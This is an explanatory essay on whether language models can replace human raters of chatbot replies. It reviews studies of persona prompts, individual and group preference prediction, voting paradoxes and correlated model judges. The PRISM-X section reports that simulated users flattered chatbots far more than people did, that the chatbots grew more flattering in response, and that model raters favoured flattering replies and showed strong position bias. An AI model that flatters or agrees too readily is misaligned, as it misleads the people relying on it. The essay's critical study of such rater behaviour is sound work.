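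The problem persists in newer models. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5.2, found that persona prompts were the least stable of the prompting methods it compared and often performed worst. They failed for some of the groups they were meant to represent, such as people over 50. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) suggests that part of the difficulty comes from trying to predict individuals, because a group's average is easier to estimate than any one member's judgement. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), however, starts from the hypothesis that descriptions help most on survey questions where people's answers vary widely, since the model's default answer is then wrong for many people.

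### Agreement with people's own choices

*Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared models' choices with those of the people described. Each model read a description of a person, picked the option that person would most likely prefer, and rated its own certainty from 1 to 100. A rating of about 80 or more counted as certain. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the best of the four models overall.

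| Dataset | What the model predicted | Agreement, all cases | Agreement when certain | Share of cases where certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which chatbot reply a person preferred | 72.8% | about 90% | 12% |
| OpinionQA | A person's answer to a survey question | 63.5% | 80% | 16% |
| Empathetic Conversation | A person's reaction to an upsetting news article | 59.1% | too few cases | under 1% |
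| Personal Reddit | Which reply matched a person's stated details | 94.6% | 94% | 46% |

The average is 72.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. It falls to 65% without the Personal Reddit dataset, where the task was mostly to match a reply to details in the description. For example, if the description mentions a love of the outdoors and one reply is about hiking, the answer is obvious.

Only PRISM involved choices between chatbot replies, and there the description seems to have contributed very little. When Dong and colleagues reduced each description to the person's religion, GPT-4's agreement with people's choices stayed at 73%. The number of certain answers fell from 120 to 92, and 88% of those 92 were right. The researchers attribute this to one of the two replies often being plainly better, whoever was reading. On the survey questions, where neither answer is better, the same change lowered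 agreement from 63% to 59% and the number of certain answers from 480 to 10.

A high agreement rate with a persona in the prompt is therefore weak evidence that the persona affected the model's choices. To check, a developer would need to run the same pairs without the persona. The PRISM results also suggest that a model can rate itself certain because a pair is easy, not because it has useful information about the person. Some models' certainty ratings are also poor guides to accuracy. GPT-3.5 was right on 57% of survey questions when it rated itself certain and 58% when it did not.

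People given the same descriptions did about as well as GPT-4. For 300 of the survey questions, three people read the description and predicted the answer. Their majority vote was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. When certain, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 cases and the people in 30 of 42, but these are too few cases to say that either was better. Since both were right about 63% of the time overall, the main limit is probably the information in the description.

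Such a comparison requires a real person whose choices are known, but many persona datasets describe invented people. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 of these from US census data. They added scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), along with values, quirks and mannerisms, and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle. The dataset contains 317,200 pairs of replies.

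For each pair, GPT-4 answered a question and then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the persona's choice. When GPT-4 played the persona and judged the pairs, it chose the rewritten answer 96% of the time, but this mostly shows that GPT-4 can recognise its own portrayal of the person. Castricato and colleagues also had 80 people imitate 20 of the personas. GPT-4's agreement with these people was high, with kappa mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. This shows only that the model and the participants portray a character in the same way, as with the graduate students who played beginners and developers in *From Feelings to Metrics*.

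Consistent choices also don't show that a model chooses as the described person would. In the tutoring experiment by Puech and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna played invented students and made the same choice in all four repeated runs on 73% to 79% of prompts, but there were no real students' choices to compare with these.

### Past choices in place of a description

Developers can also tell the model what a person likes. The judge prompt in *P-GenRM* (2026) includes the user's self-description and replies they preferred in the past. The one in *EpiPersona* (2026) includes a "preference profile" and asks for a "rational, preference-consistent judgment". That instruction could be a mistake if the aim is to predict a real choice, since people are not always consistent.

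The most detailed test of past choices is *PERSONAJUDGE*, published in July 2026. Researchers at Amazon and two universities had 32 trained annotators make 4,200 judgements, half about which of two replies was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. Each annotator made 100 judgements per task, and ten did both tasks. The annotators could choose either reply or "neutral". Afterwards, they watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud.

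The prompt for each prediction contained one, two, four or eight of the annotator's past judgements. Some versions also included the spoken explanations, a log of what the annotator had clicked on and for how long, or both. With four models, this made 64 combinations. The model first decided, in a separate step, whether to answer "neutral". An answer counted as correct only if it matched that annotator's choice of A, B or neutral.

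| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among the three answers | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| No past judgements, average of four models | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgements, average of 64 combinations | 48.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no past judgements | 48.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight past judgements with explanations | 58.1% | 55.8% |

The headline gains of 9.9 and 5.8 percentage points in the last two rows come from a combination the researchers chose after comparing all 64, so a new test would probably find smaller gains. The average gains were only 2.8 and 1.4 points. Explanations helped most, raising average accuracy on helpfulness from 50.1% with judgements alone to 53.7%. Click logs lowered it to 49.2%, perhaps because the time someone spends on a reply is a poor guide to what they think of it. Accuracy stopped improving after about four examples.

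The examples did carry some information about the individual. When the researchers replaced them with another annotator's judgements, accuracy fell by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. But the method did not clearly beat the simple rule of always predicting each annotator's most common answer. If someone picks "neutral" for 60% of pairs, that rule is right 60% of the time without reading the replies. Compared with this rule, the method was 1.9 points worse on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and either difference could be due to chance.

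The design may have contributed to this. In the first step, the prompts contained equal numbers of "neutral" and "preference" examples where possible, so they didn't show how often an annotator actually chose "neutral". A developer could easily add that figure to the prompt and test whether it helps.

On helpfulness, annotators who often chose "neutral" were the hardest to simulate, with a correlation of −0.89 between their use of "neutral" and the model's accuracy. On harmlessness, the correlation was only −0.27. On both tasks, the model also did worse with annotators who often disagreed with the others. Average accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 39% to 66% on helpfulness. On the roughly one in five judgements where an annotator departed from the majority, the model was right about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The researchers point out that predicting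 the majority view would never be right in these cases.

Simulating the individual would be most useful for these people, since a model that predicts the majority view already does well for everyone else. All four models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better. Some errors will remain, because people don't always repeat their own choices. The annotators didn't judge the same pairs twice, so the study can't show how close 58% is to the best possible score.

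### One identity, several signals

A prompt can convey the same fact about a person in many ways. For example, it can state that the user is a Black man, give a name that is common among Black men, or include an earlier conversation with one. Two large tests in 2026 found that the choice of signal matters a great deal. It would hardly matter if a model used each signal to identify the group and then applied its information about that group.

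Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, gave GPT-5.2 and two small open models 14.8 million prompts in total, in which users asked for medical, legal or salary advice. The prompts signalled the user's race or gender through a name, a direct statement or a past dialogue. Some signalled race through dialect. For each question, the researchers measured how much the model's answer changed when the signal was added.

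A user's race can be signalled to the model in different ways, such as through a name or past dialogue. If two signals change the model's answers in the same way, the correlation between the changes is 1. Different signals for the same race had an average correlation of about 0.66, while the same type of signal for different races had a correlation of about 0.98. So a Black user's name affected the answers in nearly the same way as a white user's name, and less like a Black user's past dialogue.

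Some signals may not have conveyed race to the model. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it identified Black users 99% of the time from a direct statement, between 9% and 36% from a name, and less than 2% from a past dialogue. The signals also changed the prompt in other ways. A past dialogue, for instance, makes it longer and introduces new topics. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two signals led to opposite conclusions about which race got the more favourable answers.

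Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, compared six ways of signalling a user's identity across seven models. They tested for differences between genders, races and age groups on eight sets of tasks, which made 24 comparisons. A name in the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) produced a statistically significant difference in one of the 24. Real past dialogue did so in nine, and a direct statement by the user in 20. At least one other signal produced exactly the same differences as past dialogue in only two of those nine comparisons.

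Weeber and colleagues also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between signals, higher than those Tonneau and colleagues found, but the two teams measured different things. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted the answer the model gave without any signal, which leaves only the effect of the persona.

In both tests the model advised a user rather than choosing as that user would, so the exact figures may not apply to simulated raters. But Weeber and colleagues cite earlier work in which the wording of a persona also strongly affected models playing members of a group. For the job-offer replies, a developer could present the electrician's details as a statement, a short biography and a past conversation. If the preferred reply changes between versions, a result from any one of them is weak evidence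 of what electricians prefer.

### Stereotypes and lost variety

A model given only a person's group may predict the same choice for every member of that group. Suppose again that 70% of younger people and 30% of older people prefer reply B. The most accurate prediction is B for every younger person and A for every older one. Like a stereotype, a simulated population built from these predictions would erase the disagreement within each group and exaggerate the gap between them, from 40 points to 100.

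In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) found that models given group identities exaggerated the differences between groups in ratings of hate speech. They compared the majority vote of one group of people with that of another, then gave three small open models the corresponding identities. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the two groups or personas, so a lower number means more disagreement.

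| Groups compared | People | Llama 3.1 8B | Nemo 12B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Christians and atheists | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Liberals and conservatives | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Nemo came close to the human figures except on politics, where all three models showed much more disagreement than people did. The political comparison used only 96 comments, and the human figures have an advantage because a majority vote is steadier than a single model's rating. The models still differ enough that a developer couldn't assume a new one would behave like Nemo. The prompts contained little more than an instruction to adopt an identity.

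In *PERSONALLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) studied the loss of variety in choices between chatbot replies. They collected eight good replies to each of 10,402 prompts and compared two ways of simulating 1,000 users. The first gave 1,000 personas to a reward model, which is trained to score replies by how much people would like them. The second used no descriptions and made each simulated user a different weighted mixture of ten reward models.

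On the 1,000 prompts held back for testing, a single reply won a majority of the persona votes nearly 90% of the time, but a majority of the mixture votes only about half the time. At least five of the eight replies received a vote on about 30% of prompts with personas and 60% with the mixtures. Zollo and colleagues conclude that personas produced about half as much diversity as the mixtures.

The mixtures are not people, and the researchers could make them more or less varied by changing one setting, so the comparison can't show how much real users would disagree about these replies. The persona results also came from a single reward model, trained to score replies rather than play characters. A strong chat model might respond more to a persona.

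Whether more detail makes personas less flat and stereotyped depends on where the detail comes from. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of persona. The simplest had only census data such as age, sex, race and state. In the others, a language model added increasing detail, from occupation and income to political views and finally a full life story. In simulations of the US elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024, the census-only personas came closest to the real results. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the life stories, every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election.

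The added detail also shifted answers on other subjects, for instance towards more expensive but environmentally friendly cars. Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare these with. The election results probably arose because the model filled gaps in the descriptions with plausible details that leaned in one direction. Few studies guard against this problem. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas and found that 27 targeted an undifferentiated "general population" and only 22 discussed whether their personas were representative.

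Defenders of simulation can reply that a few demographic labels describe anyone poorly, and that models should instead be given what people have written or chosen themselves. *Synthia* (2025) supports this for survey opinions. Its personas, which a model wrote from real people's social media posts, generally matched the spread of human answers better than purely invented personas, many of which contradicted themselves. The training experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues also supports this, since a person's past ratings were far more useful than their age, gender, race and education.

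This reply is probably right about where useful information comes from. Li and colleagues' life stories were long but did not describe real people. For choices between chatbot replies, however, *PERSONAJUDGE* provides the best direct evidence, and it found that real past choices with explanations gave modest gains and helped least with the people who were hardest to predict. The explanations also took about five times as long to collect per judgement as the click logs. A developer who wants this information has to recruit the person and pay for their time, which offsets part of the saving from using a simulated rater.

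## Do the model's choices match those of a group of people?

Predicting a particular person's choice is hard, but a developer comparing two chatbots may only need to know which one people prefer overall. Individual quirks partly cancel out in a large group, so a model could be wrong about many individuals and still be right about the group. Testing this requires defining the group's preference, which can be unclear even when everyone's choices are known.

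### Nine people, three replies

Suppose nine people rank the three job-offer replies, where A offers sympathy, B offers a plan and C asks questions.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

A has the most first places, with four. But B beats each of the other replies head to head, since five of the nine people prefer it to A and six prefer it to C. C wins if B drops out for having the fewest first places, because B's two supporters then switch to their second choice, C, which beats A by five to four.

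So "the reply that most people would want" could mean any of the three. A developer who wants to give the most people their favourite would show A, although five of the nine like it least. One who wants to annoy no one would show B, which nobody ranked last. Head-to-head comparisons can also fail to produce a winner. If three people rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

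The developer could instead report the share of people who put each reply first, which is 44% for A, 22% for B and 33% for C. A simulated rater that always picks A correctly identifies the most popular reply but gives A a share of 100% instead of 44%. Researchers have compared models with the majority's choice, the shares, the average rating and the overall ranking of several chatbots, and a model can match one of these without matching the others.

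### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

Suppose each person has a 70% chance of picking the more popular of two replies. Two people then agree if both pick the popular reply or both pick the other one:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

If 70% of people prefer one of two replies and 30% prefer the other, two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time. A model that always picks the popular reply agrees with a random person 70% of the time, even though it uses no information about individuals, but its choices split 100 to 0 rather than 70 to 30. A model that picks the popular reply at random 70% of the time would reproduce the group's split, but it would agree with a random person only 58% of the time. A developer therefore has to choose between maximizing agreement and matching the group's split.

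The model looks even better if researchers compare its choices with the majority's. The model that always picks the popular reply would then score 100%.

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, had 288 people compare written arguments for banning single-use plastics, with about 58 people judging each of 50 pairs. GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority on 72.0% of pairs, while two people judging the same pair agreed 56.0% of the time.

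These two percentages are not directly comparable, because one measures how often the model agrees with a majority and the other how often people agree with individuals. If every pair had split people 67 to 33, two people would agree about 56% of the time. A model that matched the majority on 72% of such pairs would agree with a random person about 57% of the time (0.72 × 0.67 + 0.28 × 0.33), barely more than another person would. The model's true rate of agreement with a random person is probably somewhat higher, because real pairs vary in how evenly they split people and the model may have made most of its mistakes on the close ones. Even so, the difference in what is measured probably accounts for most of the 16-point gap.

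### 530 people and their simulated counterparts

An experiment published in May 2026 tested the group and its individual members together. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, went back to people who had rated chatbot replies for the PRISM dataset two years earlier, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, took part again. Each person chatted with four chatbots side by side without knowing which was which. All four were built on Llama models:

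- an unmodified chatbot
- one trained on the pooled choices of all PRISM participants
- one trained on the same choices but also adapted to the individual participant
- one that received a description of the participant in its prompt.

The participants did this four times, talking about anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. They ranked the four chatbots at the end of each round.

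GPT-4o then played each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, a statement of their values, and their own description of how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the person's four conversations and then ranked the chatbots. In the other, it held its own conversations with the chatbots before ranking them. The comparison covered 1,855 sets of conversations from 497 people.

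| Measure | GPT-4o reads the person's conversations | GPT-4o holds its own conversations | The person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the chatbots' overall strengths | 0.99 | 0.98 | |
| Same favourite chatbot | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Similarity of the full ranking (Kendall's tau) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The overall strengths come from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to full rankings. A chatbot's chance of ranking first is its strength divided by the total strength of all four. People ranked the individually adapted chatbot highest, narrowly ahead of the one trained on pooled choices, followed by the unmodified one and then the one with a description in its prompt. GPT-4o produced the same order when it held its own conversations, but swapped the top two when it read people's conversations.

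A correlation of 0.99 is less impressive than it sounds because it is based on only four chatbots. The swap also affected one of the experiment's main questions, whether adapting to individuals improves on training with everyone's choices. But people's rankings did not clearly separate those two chatbots either, so a simulation was unlikely to answer the question.

On individual choices, GPT-4o did much worse. A tau of 0.22 means it put about 61% of pairs of chatbots in the same order as the person, and a tau of 0.11 means about 56%. Guessing would give 50%, and the person's own consistency corresponds to about 79%.

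A simulation can reproduce the group's order but fail to predict individuals' choices, because the group result doesn't depend on matching each ranking to the right person. The odds that Kirk and colleagues report imply that people ranked the four chatbots first about 33%, 31%, 20% and 16% of the time. A program that drew favourites at random in these proportions would reproduce the group result almost perfectly, but it would match only about 27% of individuals' favourites. Always choosing the adapted chatbot would match about 33%. GPT-4o did no better than that after its own conversations (32.3%), but it did better after reading the person's conversations (40.1%), so the conversations, the profile or both gave it some information about the individual.

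The human figure of 68.8% probably overstates how predictable people are, because it comes from comparing each person's ranking of the four chatbots with their own scores from the same sitting. People would probably have been less consistent if they had repeated the task a few days later.

Position bias was also much stronger in the simulation. The layout was random, so each position should have held the favourite about 25% of the time. People chose the chatbot in the first position 24.1% of the time and the one in the last position 28.6% of the time. When GPT-4o read their conversations, it chose the first 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0%. After holding its own conversations, it chose the first 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%. The random layout evened out this bias in the overall ranking, but the bias still affected individual choices.

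The simulated raters were closer to people in other preferences, with both favoring longer, more specific and more flattering replies to about the same degree. GPT-4o was worse at acting as the user than at choosing between replies. Simulated users tended to raise familiar policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work, while only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. The simulated conversations were also much more similar to one another than the real ones, especially on emotional wellbeing. On a scale from 1 to 10, simulated users averaged 3.4 for flattering or agreeing too readily with the chatbot, compared with 1.2 for people.

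In response, the chatbots also became more opinionated and more flattering. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it therefore judged different replies from those the person had seen, which probably explains part of its lower accuracy.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Kirk and colleagues call their persona prompts a fairly naive method that doesn't show the limit of what simulation can do. They released the paired human and simulated data, so others can run the same test on stronger models.

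### What averaging hides

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between groups and individuals. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants. In each conversation, a person used one assistant for maths tutoring or for writing a document, then rated it from 1 to 10. GPT-4o played the users in new conversations with the same assistants, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated the results.

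With a profile of each user, the rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents. Without profiles, it was 0.61 and 0.55. These correlations compare 27 averages per task, each covering about 17 conversations, such as one assistant's average rating on problems of one difficulty, so they don't show how well the simulation predicted the rating of a single conversation.

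When two people wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, they rated it differently in 78.5% of cases, and by more than one point in 41.9%. For tutoring, which had only 34 such pairs, the figures were 85.3% and 55.9%. Averaging over 17 conversations removes much of this variation from both the human and the simulated ratings, so their averages can match well even if most of the individual ratings don't.

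The profiles also contained information that a new simulation would lack, because Dou and colleagues extracted them from the conversations they were trying to reproduce. This information included how long the user's messages were and which mathematical ideas the user already understood. As in the PRISM experiment, judging real conversations was easier than simulating new ones. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, the correlation between its ratings and those of the people who had held them was 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents.

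Developers may accept these limits because simulation costs less. A simulated conversation with a profile cost about 10 cents, while a human conversation cost $5.33 for tutoring and $6.50 for documents.

### Do the shares match?

A developer who wants to know how many people prefer each reply, as well as which reply wins, can estimate this by running the same comparison many times and counting the model's choices. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, did so with a negotiation exercise from a company that sells communication training. At each of 23 points in the dialogue, people chose between a line from the company's script and one written by a Llama 3 model. Each of the 38 participants judged about half of the exercise, so roughly 19 people judged each pair.

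Gemini 2.0 Flash judged every pair 50 times, with the order shuffled. The temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, was set to 1.2 to make its choices more varied. The share of runs in which Gemini chose the Llama line had a correlation of 0.656 with the share of people who chose it, so Gemini tended to choose the line more often when more people did.

The model's choices can correlate perfectly with people's even when the percentages differ widely. Suppose 40%, 50% and 60% of people choose the Llama line at three points in the dialogue, and the model chooses it in 10%, 50% and 90% of runs. The correlation is 1, but the model is off by 30 percentage points at the first and third. Lu and colleagues report only the correlation, so their result doesn't show that Gemini's 50 votes can replace a poll of people.

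The temperature setting also affects the shares. If a model chooses a reply 90% of the time at a temperature of 1, it will choose it about 86% of the time at 1.2 and 75% at 2. A researcher can make the same model look nearly unanimous or evenly divided by changing the temperature, so the shares mean little until the researcher adjusts them to match real people's choices. The human shares were also uncertain. With 19 people, the measured share will typically be about 11 points above or below a true share of 50%, which limits how strong the correlation could have been even for a perfect model.

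In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (September 2026), Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues tested separately whether language models could predict the order and the level of people's ratings. The ratings came from 321 first-year high school students in Japan, who had answered biology questions, received feedback written by a language model, and rated it from 1 to 3 on six qualities, such as how easy it was to understand. There were six types of feedback, including encouraging, comprehensive and step-by-step versions, so the models had 36 average ratings to predict.

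Six models rated the same feedback, first without information about the students and then with randomly chosen students' answers to a personality questionnaire. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means that the model's 36 averages fall in the same order as the students'. The error is the average distance between the model's averages and the students'.

| Model | Rank correlation, no information | Rank correlation, personality | Error, no information | Error, personality |
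|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Including the personality answers brought all six models' ratings closer to the students' ratings but improved the ranking of the feedback for only three models. Without those answers, the smallest model had the lowest error but could barely predict which feedback the students liked better. It mostly gave middle scores, which are never far from the average on a three-point scale. A low error is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict what a group prefers.

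Furuhashi and colleagues also tested predictions for individual students. Without any of a student's past ratings, the models' scores often had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the student's own. Adding six of the student's past ratings helped every model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the highest correlation, 0.479. For the group averages, the same examples brought most of the larger models' ratings closer to the students' but often didn't improve the ranking, and sometimes made it worse. The researchers suggest that these models may already represent the average student, and that a few individual examples can disrupt this representation.

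When the larger models' ratings were far from the students' average, they were usually too high. GPT-5's rating was at least a full point too high in 65 cases and never that far too low. Of those 65 cases, 29 involved the comprehensive feedback. Completeness seems to have raised the students' ratings less than the models' ratings. If the same is true of chatbot replies, simulated raters would rate thorough replies above ones that people find easier to use.

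### When the group result is wrong too

Models can be unreliable about groups as well as individuals, despite what the chatbot rankings in the PRISM experiment might suggest. *LLMAdBench*, the collection of human choices between ways of placing advertisements in chatbot replies, is an example. The advertisement could come before the reply, early in it, late in it or after it, and the rest of the reply stayed the same. For 258 conversations, people compared each pair of positions on six questions, including which version they preferred overall, and could answer "tie".

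The researchers used the overall preferences to calculate a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so each would be 0.25 if people had no preference. When the advertisement had no label, people liked it best late in the reply, where it scored 0.352, compared with 0.281 at the end. When a label marked it as sponsored, they preferred the end (0.364) to the late position (0.252).

Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, judged the same pairs. All eight preferred the advertisement at the end when it had a label, and seven also did when it had none. Their choices therefore mostly failed to reproduce the label's effect on people's favourite position. Some models also preferred the end far more strongly than people did. Claude's score for the end was 0.688 without a label and 0.846 with one. Averaging over more conversations would not correct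 this, because the models leaned the same way throughout.

On single comparisons, the models matched the human answer 44% to 48% of the time with a label and 46% to 50% without one. Random guessing among the three answers would match 33% of the time. These results are hard to judge because *LLMAdBench* keeps only one person's answer to each question and doesn't measure how often a second person would have agreed. If people often disagree about where an advertisement should go, even a model that always chose the majority's answer would score well below 100%.

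Two other results suggest that the models could have done better. Swapping the order of the two versions changed the judges' verdicts in 31% of comparisons on average, and in 24% for the most consistent judge. And when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on part of the human data, its accuracy on new conversations rose from 40.3% to 50.5% with labels and from 36.5% to 55.8% without them. Before this training it was less accurate than all eight large models, and afterwards it was more accurate than all of them, so people's choices followed a pattern that the large models had missed.

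### Why a panel of models is not a crowd

If one model is unreliable, a developer might ask several and take a vote. This works well when the judges make their mistakes independently. If nine independent judges are each right 60% of the time on a choice between two replies, their majority is right about 73% of the time. If all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge.

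Most panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose each of n judges gives a score with an error, the errors all have variance σ² (a measure of how widely they scatter), and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ. The variance of the panel's average error is:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Adding judges shrinks only the part that is divided by n. The table takes σ² as 1.

| Judges | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.4) |
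|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.475 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.406 |

With a correlation of 0.4, eight judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that figure above two and a half. The formula also leaves out any bias that the judges share, which neither a panel nor repeated runs of one model can remove.

In *LLMAdBench*, a majority vote of eight judges was about as accurate as the best single judge. The majority was right 47.87% of the time with labels, compared with 48.14% for the best judge, and 50.43% without labels, compared with 50.32%. The average kappa between two judges was about 0.4, which is only moderate agreement, but kappa can't be used as ρ in the formula because it also counts the cases where both judges are right. Judges can disagree on many items and still share a bias that voting doesn't remove, as most of these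 did in preferring the end of the reply.

People share biases too, and a crowd can be wrong about a fact, but a taste that most of a group shares is part of the correct answer when the question is what the group prefers. A vote among models will keep any taste that most of the models share, which is an error if people don't share it.

A developer can instead learn how much weight to give each judge. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combined ten model judges that each scored replies on one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. The best single judge explained 35% of the variation in the target preferences, the plain average of all ten explained 50%, and a small neural network trained to combine the scores explained 58%.

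The preferences, however, came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. The study shows that ten judges together can predict another model's role-play better than one can, but not that they can predict people. The Qwen3-8B result is better evidence for learning from known choices, because people made those choices.

### Which people?

A model may match one group perfectly when the developer needs it to match another. "Most people" in the job-offer prompt could mean chatbot users in general, people who have recently lost a job, or the adults of one country. Career advisers might prefer a reply that none of these groups would choose. Researchers often use the participants they can recruit. The participants in *LLMAdBench* were university students and researchers, and those in the original PRISM study were more often white, Western and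 English-speaking than the world's population.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people, trained raters and models on emotional support. GPT-5.6 Luna replied to Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. It replied with no role, as a close friend or as a therapist. The raters scored how much each reply soothed the user, offered another way to see the situation, or endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was to blame.

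Two people from a university counselling programme rated 60 replies. Ninety-four adults in the United States rated the same 60 replies and 30 more, with about three people per reply. Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max also rated them. The table gives a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
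| Two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Claude and the trained raters' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Qwen and the trained raters' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude and the lay raters' average | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Qwen and the lay raters' average | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Claude and Qwen | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Both models were closer to the trained raters than to the lay raters on all three behaviours. On endorsing, they also agreed with the trained raters' average more than the two trained raters agreed with each other. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models were better than the experts, because an average is less noisy than either person's ratings. The trained raters' agreement of 0.40 is also based on only 60 replies, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64.

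Part of the gap between models and lay people comes from noise. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with each other about endorsing (reliability was 0.08, where 1 is perfect), so an average of three of them is still unreliable. The instructions also favoured agreement with the trained raters, because the models used the trained raters' scoring guide while the lay raters used an adapted version. Nobody asked the models to predict what lay people would think, so the study doesn't show how well they could have done that.

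The groups also differed in what they noticed. A majority of the lay raters spotted only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsing that both trained raters marked. Lay people found the replies written as a friend and those written as a therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), although the friend replies endorsed the user's view more often.

If a user writes that their old employer laid them off out of spite, one reply might agree and another might gently suggest other reasons. Lay raters may like the two equally, while a counsellor would see an important difference. A developer who wants to know which reply users will enjoy needs a rater that matches users, even where users overlook something. But the developer needs a rater that matches trained people to find replies that reinforce a user's one-sided account. On this evidence, current models are already closer to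 trained people than to users.

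## What evidence would justify replacing human raters?

If a simulated rater agrees with people on 80% of pairs of replies, a developer still can't tell whether it is safe to replace human raters, because the figure doesn't show how hard the pairs were or which chatbot benefited from the mistakes.

### Why the agreement rate isn't enough

A model might agree with people on 95% of pairs where one reply is plainly better and on 60% of close pairs. Its overall agreement rate would then be 88% on a test where four-fifths of the pairs are easy, and 67% on a test where only one-fifth are. A developer who tests the model on replies from a good chatbot and a bad one, then uses it to compare two good ones, will overestimate how often it agrees with people.

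The direction of the model's mistakes matters as well. Suppose people split evenly between chatbots X and Y over 1,000 pairs, and the model's choice differs from theirs on 200. If 100 of these mistakes favour each chatbot, the model's choices also split evenly. If 150 favour X and 50 favour Y, X wins by 600 to 400. A model that made 150 mistakes in each direction would agree with people on only 70% of pairs, rather than 80%, but its overall result would be right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two systems are nearly tied, even a modest bias can create a false winner.

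There is also no accepted threshold for how often a model must agree with human raters. People disagree with each other, so 80% agreement could be far better or far worse than another person would achieve. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) therefore compares the model with an additional human rater.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

The test needs at least three people who label many of the same items. Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara and the model all compare the same 100 pairs of replies. The researcher first checks how often Ana and the model each match Ben and Cara. If Ana and Ben choose reply A and Cara chooses B, Ana matches one of the other two people. If the model chooses B, it also matches one of those two, so Ana and the model tie on that pair.

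Suppose the model matches the other raters better than Ana does on 20 of 100 pairs, Ana does better on 25, and they tie on 55. Ties count for both, so the model is at least as good as Ana on 75% of pairs, and she is at least as good as the model on 80%.

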